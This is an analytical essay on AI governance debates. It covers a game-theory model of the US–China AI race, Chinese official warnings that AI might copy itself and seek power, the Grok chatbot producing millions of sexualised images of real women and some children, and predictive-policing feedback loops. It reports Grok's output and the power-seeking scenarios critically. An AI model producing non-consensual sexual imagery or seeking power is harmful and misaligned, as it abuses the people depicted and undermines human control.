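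If leaders think there is an 80% chance that the rival will slow down, slowing has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they slow down. If a newspaper campaign then persuades them that the chance is only 60%, slowing gives 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. The rival sees them racing, makes the same calculation and races too. Each side ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had slowed down. The campaigners will feel vindicated, although the rival would have slowed down if left alone. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology make this argument about real policy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. They think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because believing it can make it come true.

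There is a little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant told one meeting there that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is consistent with the game.

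The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world. Racing now gives 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down, whatever *p* is. Each country races even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so both end up with 2. Kinder language about China would no longer help, because the problem is no longer mistrust. The two countries would need an agreement that penalizes cheating. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would restore the first game, but if inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be 4.

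Inspection would be hard because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count missiles, and tests of what the systems can do are often wrong. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. An agreement would probably have to begin with chips and data centres, which inspectors can find.

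The doom story, by contrast, gives leaders a reason to slow down. If they thought a country that raced would probably lose control of its own AI, so that racing had a payoff of 1 whatever the rival did, they would do better to slow down as long as there was at least a one in four chance that the rival would too. Critics who want less talk of both extinction and arms races may find that talk of extinction limits talk of arms races.

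### Who benefits

Of the critics' four claims, the one about power has the most support here. *Transformer* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In February 2025, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", as Povolny (2025) recounts in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*.

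People also use the race to argue for almost any policy. The Biden administration cited it when it stopped exports of advanced chips to China. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, cited it in favour of spreading American technology as widely as possible, and the chipmaker Nvidia holds that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, warned that it would help China take the lead. Since the race is used to justify both selling chips and withholding them, other factors must be deciding the policy, including commercial interest and forecasts about AGI. Officials who thought AGI was close wanted to cut off China's supply of chips, while several of Trump's advisers think AGI is far away and care more about market share.

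Both kinds of speaker have used the race story against people who warn of extinction. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's existential threat with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese AI governance officials. The accusation resembles the confusion of Chinese people with the Chinese state that McInerney describes. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

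The AI safety community has been on both sides, however. Jason Matheny, who worked on Biden's technology policy, had earlier studied existential risk at the institute that produced *Racing to the Precipice*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies should build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two think tanks that influenced the chip controls. It also provides most of the funding for *Transformer*, which acknowledges this and published one of the sharpest attacks on the policy.

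### The case for staying ahead

Self-interested speakers may still be right about China, and American politicians of both parties think the rivalry is real. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). A year later, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

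There is a serious argument for racing, and it concerns nuclear deterrence. Advanced AI might be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or stop its missiles in flight. A country that had held back on AI could then lose its nuclear deterrent against a rival that had not. Rendall and colleagues report this worry while opposing a race, and they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is wrong, the loss could be permanent. People who fear extinction cannot easily dismiss that possibility as speculative, because their own argument is also about an unprecedented disaster that allows no second attempt. A person can also reject the idea of a clash of civilisations and still prefer that the Chinese government, which has persecuted the Uyghurs, not control the first superintelligence.

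A lead could also improve safety. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. The leading team therefore takes more precautions as its lead grows, from almost none when it is barely ahead to all of them when it is far in front. Bessent has made a similar argument about diplomacy, saying that Chinese officials have constructive discussions about AI with the United States because it is ahead.

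But in the model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, and an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis which concludes that the race to AGI is mostly among firms headquartered in the US. Keeping chips from China does not widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Only a rule that binds both companies could relieve the competitive pressure between them, and anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety has to be willing to give up some of it. The race with China is the usual argument against such rules, though some company leaders now ask for a slowdown themselves.

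Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Fear of falling behind could also start a war, since a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act in a crisis while it still has one.

### What China is doing

The risk to the United States of slowing down depends partly on whether China is racing for the same thing. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be. According to *Transformer*, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. The Chinese government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would require, though competition for chips and electricity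 is intense in both countries.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. In November 2026 jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence*, reported that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". It seems to him that these firms now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If they come to believe in it, the absence of state plans in 2026 will not be very reassuring. A government can also change its plans quickly when it sees an opportunity, so China's behavior while the United States is racing is imperfect evidence of how it would behave if the United States slowed down.

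Chinese officials have meanwhile been writing about loss of control for longer than many Americans realise. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this language to a safety framework of September 2024, which could not rule out that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A revision in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and in July Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". A newer framework warns that AI development may become self-accelerating, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

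On November 16, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is weak evidence of restraint, though, because it may express only the journal's own view and does not call for slowing down.

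In September 2026 China's minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials have also dismissed some warnings from the American companies as "fearmongering" and see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. An American who proposes restraint therefore risks seeming naive about China to other Americans and deceptive to the Chinese.

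Even so, the two governments have begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

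China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that new American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations. Neither government has promised to slow down. But leaders who believe a race is unavoidable have little reason to discuss guardrails, and an incident channel gives each side a way to learn that an attack by an AI system was an accident before treating it as an act of war.

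## Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. Most were of women, and some were of children. Grok was doing what its users asked, so the case is a clear example of a present harm rather than of a machine escaping human control. The dates of government responses are known, so the case can also be used to test the distraction argument.

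### The counts

Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph of a real person, and it posted the result publicly. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

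The three New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of these images through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

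The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The Center, for example, included anyone in underwear or swimwear. No classifier can tell whether the person in a picture agreed to it, so none of these figures is strictly a count of abuse. The estimate for children is the least precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

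On January 8, X restricted the account's image tools to paying users. On January 14, it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues noted that neither change covered Grok's own app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

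A team at Delft University of Technology measured what remained on X itself. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) report that X refused their request for research data, so they used ten of their own accounts to collect public conversations from mid-February to late March. An AI model screened about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image. One person checked every flagged conversation, to limit how many people had to look at them. In 1,526 conversations, or 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it.

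These figures don't show that abuse fell from 65% of images to 3%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and had no data from before the restrictions. But the abuse clearly continued. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, so X could probably have reduced the abuse a good deal by suspending a few accounts, though their owners could then have opened new ones.

### Abuse as an exercise of power

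Feminist legal scholars call this image-based sexual abuse, which broadly means creating or sharing nude or sexual images of people without their consent. They judge an image by what one person has done to another, whereas a moderator enforcing an ordinary content rule judges it by how much of the body it shows. Musk chose to post his own bikini picture as a joke, and it did him no harm. A stranger who makes such a picture from a nurse's photograph shows her and everyone who knows her that he can do it whenever he likes.

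The choice of some targets supports this reading. According to Indicator, they included a Holocaust survivor and a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and sexual interest is a poor explanation for either choice. Many users were probably just following a craze, which may make them less malicious, but the woman in the picture still has no control over it.

Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on X in which copyright owners had a better remedy than the women pictured. Researchers reported sexual images as non-consensual nudity, and three weeks later X had removed none of them. When they reported images for breach of copyright, X removed them quickly.

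Fontana and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study by the legal scholar Clare McGlynn and others, who interviewed 75 people about the harms of this abuse. Besides immediate distress, they found isolation, ruptured social lives and what they called existential threat. This is close to what Whittaker meant when she objected to Hinton's use of "existential", because the abuse can end a woman's life as she knew it without threatening humanity's survival.

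The writer Laura Bates, who founded the Everyday Sexism Project, made the political argument in *The New Age of Sexism* (2025), before the Grok case. In Prospect's *Laura Bates* (2025), she describes a website that carried hundreds of fake images and videos of thirty female British politicians, which received 12.6 million views. She considers this an existing threat to democracy. A woman deciding whether to stand for her local council has to weigh the risk of becoming a target. Grok made the threat more immediate, because the picture could appear in the replies to a woman's own post. Her easiest defence is to stop posting photographs or leave the platform. But Bates's figures count views of the images and do not show how many women have withdrawn from public life.

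Bates also says that 98% of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99% of those feature women. The Grok counts were less lopsided. In the Delft sample, 81% of the targets appeared to be women and the rest men. A model classified about 23% of the targets as private individuals, but its sorting of people by public role was right only about half the time.

### Decisions that made it easy

Adele (2026), in *‘The New Age of Sexism’*, quotes Bates as writing that the inequalities of today's society are "being baked into" the foundations of a new world. With Grok, we can name some of the decisions involved.

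- In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" intended for sexual content, according to TechSpot.
- For most of that year Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people, as Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of it.
- X put the image tool and the audience in the same place. Earlier abusers had needed a separate tool and somewhere else to publish.
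- The company let users edit pictures of strangers without any sign of the stranger's consent, which Klein and D'Ignazio's feminist design principles would have ruled out.
- X's first response to the outcry was to reserve the feature for subscribers. An audit that Fontana and colleagues cite argued that this made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

Bates had told *Prospect* that technology companies don't adopt known fixes that would reduce engagement, which brings in their advertising revenue. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news that week could also explain the engagement. X blamed users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

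### Investigations and laws

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on January 5, set a deadline of January 9 and opened a formal investigation on January 12, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later it had still made no findings. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on October 14. It can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. But its investigation excludes xAI because the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom limited power over images that people create with standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports.

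The European Commission opened a case in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act and had not decided it by December 3. That law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In March, a Dutch court ordered the app disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026).

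The largest change in the law came from the European Parliament, where 57 members called on January 15 for a ban on nudification apps. Parliament backed one in March by 569 votes to 45, and it took effect on December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which prohibits AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so it can apply to a general chatbot as well as an app built for abuse.

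Lawmakers based the ban mainly on consent, as feminist scholars had urged, but it also depends on what the image shows. It may therefore not cover the many Grok images that put women in swimwear. Enforcement has also started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

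### Did talk of extinction delay action?

Ofcom took a week to open its case, and the EU took less than eleven months to propose, pass and apply a ban, which is fast for the EU. These quick responses are only weak evidence against the claim that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because few people were talking about extinction in January 2026.

The autumn of 2023 is a better test, because the extinction warnings were then at their height. Britain enacted the Online Safety Act that October, days before the Bletchley summit. The act made it a crime to share fake intimate images and is the basis of Ofcom's case against X. British ministers and legislators were evidently able to deal with extinction risk and image abuse at the same time.

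The EU's record from the same period supports the critics more. Its negotiators agreed the AI Act that December, with rules for the most powerful models but no ban on nudification apps. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the later work on the ban, told Euronews that people saw "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. But Euronews also explains that EU law had treated deepfakes as a matter of privacy and transparency, which suggests that lawmakers misunderstood the harm more than that they lacked time to address it. Similarly, Bates says that a 22-page Europol report on deepfakes mentioned women once, and that people generally saw deepfakes as a danger to male politicians and elections. If anything drew attention away from women in that case, it was another near-term worry about AI.

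Extinction was a prominent subject again in September 2026, when AI companies issued their own warnings. That month, Ofcom told technology firms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

Trade and competition explain the delays better. Bates recalls that the British government at one point seemed willing to weaken the Online Safety Act for a trade deal with the United States. The US government has since joined Musk's effort to overturn a separate €120 million EU fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The package that contained the nudification ban also postponed EU rules on high-risk AI, such as hiring software. Supporters of the postponement argued that Europe had to make AI easier to use if it wanted "to be competitive", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of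 certain rules on artificial intelligence*. This resembles the arms-race story much more than the doom story. Some of the delay also comes from fair procedure, since Ofcom has to let X respond to any provisional findings.

### Would safety researchers' measures have prevented it?

Safety researchers commonly ask for testing before release, incident reporting and liability. Testers could easily have found this problem, since enormous numbers of users found it within days. But safety researchers' tests usually concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, and Grok could have passed them all. xAI also seems to have lacked the will to prevent the problem more than it lacked information, since it had already advertised a mode for sexual content. A test would have helped only if it covered sexual abuse and somebody outside the company could act on a bad result.

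The two agendas come closest on this last point. Bates wants governments to regulate technology at the point of release, as they do in other industries. The EU ban now does this for sexual images by requiring safeguards before a system enters the market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). X's risk reports also show why neither camp should trust companies to decide what they assess. Fontana and colleagues call for independent audits, and safety researchers who want outsiders to check a model for deception need much the same access as those auditors would. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems, says X also blocked its research into these images (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*).

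Incident reporting would have added little on X, where the abuse was public from the start. It would matter more for Grok's separate app, whose output outsiders cannot count. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. But incident reports mainly help regulators learn from failures, while a woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself needs someone to remove it that day.

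Liability would probably have been the most effective safeguard. If a court had awarded $1,000 for each abusive image, and only a tenth of the 1.8 million sexualised images of women had qualified, xAI would have owed $180 million for nine days of images. A larger safety team would have been cheap by comparison. American plaintiffs are already suing, and Vergnolle cites a complaint that xAI failed to build "industry-standard guardrails". But laws written to address catastrophes may not help them. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and harms of similar gravity. It is unclear whether thousands of separate humiliations would have met that standard, so critics and safety researchers who both support liability could still disagree about how serious a harm must be to trigger it.

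They have less in common on apps built for abuse. Testing a nudification app before release would reveal nothing new, because it is designed to cause harm. Governments have to ban such apps, find the people who run them and cut off their payments and hosting. That is hard, and a study that Fontana and colleagues cite found that a new American regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums where people make these images. Safety researchers' proposals mostly concern the few companies that train the most powerful models, whereas a nudification app can run on a model far too weak to raise concerns about extinction.

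## Predictive policing and the proposal of algorithmic reparation

Grok made abusive images because its users asked for them, but predictive policing software can do harm even when its users only want to prevent crime. The software forecasts where crimes will happen, or who will commit them, mostly from police records. Those records show where officers have looked for crime, so the forecasts can send patrols back to the neighbourhoods they already watch most closely. Computer scientists have proposed corrections, but some critics reply that a corrected system would still be unjust and that algorithms should help repair past disadvantage.

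### How patrols produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. Police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps only because they used to patrol the first more. The software rates the first district as more dangerous and sends every patrol there. The officers record another 100 incidents, and nobody records any in the second district. The first now has 160 of the 200 recorded incidents. Its share has risen from 60% to 80% although crime in the two districts is still equal, and a police chief who checks the forecast against the records will think it was right.

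In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a widely used American product, on Oakland's police records of drug crime. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had about 200 times more recorded drug arrests than other places, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. But Lum and Isaac estimated from a national health survey and census data that drug users lived all over the city.

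This was a simulation, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that she and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. She answered the objection that people don't always take drugs at home by saying that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. These are good reasons, but the choice probably made the problem look worse than it would be for burglary, because officers find most drug possession themselves, whereas victims usually report a burglary regardless of where police patrol.

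In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a model to work out how much this matters. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district, and the mix of colours represents the software's estimate of crime in each district. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines where the only officer goes, and the ball is put back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

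When the two districts have equal crime, the urn model doesn't correct an unequal starting split. If the urn starts with 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the first district's long-run share of patrols will probably settle between 50% and 70%. The original bias persists but doesn't tend to grow, because the officer still visits both districts. The result is much worse when crime differs even slightly. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second.

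Ensign and colleagues then used crime rates from the Oakland study to compare the district with the most recorded incidents with two others. They assumed that the police should divide their patrols in proportion to crime. The last column below applies their formula for a system that gives equal weight to officers' discoveries and residents' reports:

| Busiest district compared with | Correct share of patrols | Officers' discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
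|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest district | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| A random district | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Residents' reports therefore remove most of the error in this model. But the model assumes that people everywhere report crime at its true rate, and people who distrust the police may not call them. In a separate simulation of PredPol itself, the forecasts remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

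Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of the records. Suppose two districts have equal crime and officers visit the first on 90 days out of 100 and the second on the other 10. If they find a crime on one visit in ten, they will record nine in the first district and one in the second. The correction discards 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, leaving an average of 0.9 in each. In the researchers' simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. But the correction works only if officers are equally likely to record a given offence wherever they are. If they search Black teenagers for behaviour they ignore in white ones, the corrected records will still be biased.

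### What happened when police used the software

The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, obtained PredPol's real predictions from an unprotected server. Working with Gizmodo, it found the predictions disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. The company had said its algorithm used no data on race, which "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. This is a poor defence, because in a segregated city an address reveals a lot about a person's race. But the pattern doesn't prove there was a feedback loop, since some of those neighbourhoods may have had more crime.

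In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported that, in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols that followed the algorithm and patrols that followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the more serious limitation is that the analysts also worked from police records. The trial suggests that the software was no more biased than the analysts, who may have been biased too.

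The software often did little good either. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that they almost never matched reported crimes. Plainfield's officials said they had never used the system to direct patrols, so it can't have started a feedback loop there. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which the police department's own model produced no meaningful drop in property crime.

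R Street is more hopeful about risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features such as liquor stores and vacant buildings instead of from past incidents alone. It reduced crime in several American cities, and anyone can inspect how it works. Amnesty International UK is much more critical. It points out that after police in the London borough of Lambeth began using a version of this method in 2020, they stopped and searched Black people more than four times as often as white people, and 80% of searches led to no further action. The disparity is serious, but national figures that Amnesty also gives show about the same ratio (24.5 searches per 1,000 Black people, against 5.9 per 1,000 white people), so the Lambeth figures don't show that the method widened it.

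### Crime forecasting in 2025 and 2026

PredPol no longer exists. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company started, banned predictive policing that year. The company later renamed itself Geolitica, and the police technology firm SoundThinking took over its customers. According to R Street Institute, prediction has since moved into larger products that vendors describe as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". Palantir, for example, has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations (Spitler, 2026, *Fighting Pre-Crime?*). Police agencies around San Francisco are buying data software from Peregrine, a company linked to Palantir, and critics fear that it will increase racial profiling (Firstenberg, 2026, *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*). Other American governments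 are slowing or ending their use of some of these tools, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026).

*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the US Border Patrol uses AI to search records from number-plate cameras for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag cars for officers to stop. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media found that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A feedback loop could develop here too, because if officers search only flagged cars, they never learn how many of the others were carrying drugs.

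Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. Negotiators agreed on the ban soon after the extinction warnings, so the warnings did not stop them from addressing this present harm. But the ban doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, which PredPol sold.

Britain is moving towards more predictive policing. In February 2025 Amnesty reported that at least 33 UK police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. The UK government wants an AI crime map covering England and Wales by 2030 and has put an initial £4 million into it. The map would draw on criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders, according to DIGIT. A new national centre, Police.AI, will receive £115 million over three years, according to RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance*. The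 centre's priorities include sorting digital evidence and leading the police response to deepfake intimate images, according to *Launch of PoliceAI*, and most of its announced early work is not prediction.

The crime map is part of a plan to halve knife crime and violence against women and girls within a decade, which makes it awkward for feminist critics. The Spectator's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) cites a report that police will use "predictive analytics" to target the 1,000 men who pose the greatest risk to women and girls. Many women would welcome this targeting. But a list drawn from police records may include too many men from heavily policed groups and miss violent husbands whose wives have never called the police. A map of recorded crime also misses unreported crime, and is likely to be least reliable for violence at home.

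*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil rights group Liberty, calls for independent testing before police deploy any AI system, continuous monitoring, and a ban on systems found to be discriminatory.

### From fairness to repair

In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), the sociologists Jenny Davis and Apryl Williams and the computer scientist Michael Yang call for more than tests for bias. They discuss three common standards of fairness and argue that most work on fair algorithms suffers from "algorithmic idealism", which assumes that society is basically meritocratic, so an algorithm need only remove human prejudice and statistical error to be fair.

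The simplest approach to algorithmic fairness is to ignore traits such as race and sex. Amazon tried this with a recruitment tool in 2014, but the tool had learned from ten years of data on a mostly male workforce. It gave lower scores to applicants who had attended women's colleges. When engineers tried to fix this, it kept picking up new signs of gender, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Timnit Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes how such tools can create a loop in which biased hiring produces the data for the next round of biased hiring.

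The other two standards, calibration and equal error rates, conflict. Calibration requires a risk score to mean the same thing for every group. Imagine a tool that labels 60 of 100 defendants in one group as high risk, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, police later rearrest 60% of the high-risk defendants and 20% of the low-risk ones, so the tool is calibrated. But its error rates are unequal. Of the people whom police did not rearrest, 43% in the first group had a high-risk label (24 of 56), compared with 11% in the second (8 of 72).

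This was roughly the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS made more errors of this kind about Black defendants, and the company that sold it replied that the scores were calibrated. Davis and colleagues think that neither standard is good enough, because both depend on police data being a fair measure of who is dangerous. They add that prison does more damage to poor Black families and neighbourhoods, so these would be harmed more even if the error rates were equal.

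Davis and colleagues propose algorithms that deliberately favour people whom institutions have disadvantaged, applying the wider idea that past wrongs create duties to repair. Under their proposal, Amazon's hiring tool would have raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lowered scores associated with white men. A court's risk-assessment tool would set a higher threshold for calling Black defendants high risk and adjust for heavy policing in poor communities. If a company can't make a hiring tool serve these ends, they say it should not use machine learning for hiring. They also praise campaigns to keep facial recognition out of policing. Davis and Williams have since developed the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026).

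A simple calculation shows how much the choice between fairness and repair can matter. Suppose group A holds 80 of a company's 100 posts and group B holds 20, although the two groups are equally large and equally able. Each year ten people leave, in proportion to their group's share of the posts, and the company hires ten more. It could follow any of these rules:

| New hires each year | A's posts after 7 years | A's posts after 17 years |
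|---|---|---|
| Copy the past: 8 from A, 2 from B | 80 | 80 |
| Equal hiring: 5 from each | 64 | 55 |
| Repair: 2 from A, 8 from B until the groups are about equal, then 5 from each | 49 | 50 |

Under equal hiring, A's lead shrinks by a tenth each year, so A takes about 17 years to fall to 55 posts and never quite reaches 50. Under the repair rule, A reaches 50 in about seven years. The company must then change the rule, or A would keep falling towards 20.

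Under repair, the company hires 14 people from group A over those seven years instead of 35. Most of the 21 who miss out did not benefit from the earlier bias, and many of the people who did still work there. But equal hiring leaves group B's members with fewer than half the posts for their whole careers.

Davis and colleagues want policing algorithms that "keep police out of Black communities". This is harder to defend than their hiring proposal, because people in those communities are also victims of crime and some want more patrols. Davis and colleagues also recommend that the people a system affects help design it, which is a better approach. Residents could then ask for more detectives on unsolved murders and fewer searches for cannabis.

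A forecast can also direct help instead of patrols. Chicago's police used an algorithm to score residents on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. An evaluation found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The city ended the scheme in 2019. By contrast, focused deterrence programmes identify the people at highest risk, warn them directly and offer them social services. According to R Street Institute, a review of two dozen evaluations found that most of these programmes clearly reduced violence. Davis and colleagues might not approve of them, because they still involve threats of punishment. But their results suggest that how police respond to a forecast can matter more than the algorithm.

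Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He is writing about fairness, but the problem also applies to algorithmic reparation, because a reparative score would do no more than a fair one if judges ignored it.

### Objections to algorithmic reparation

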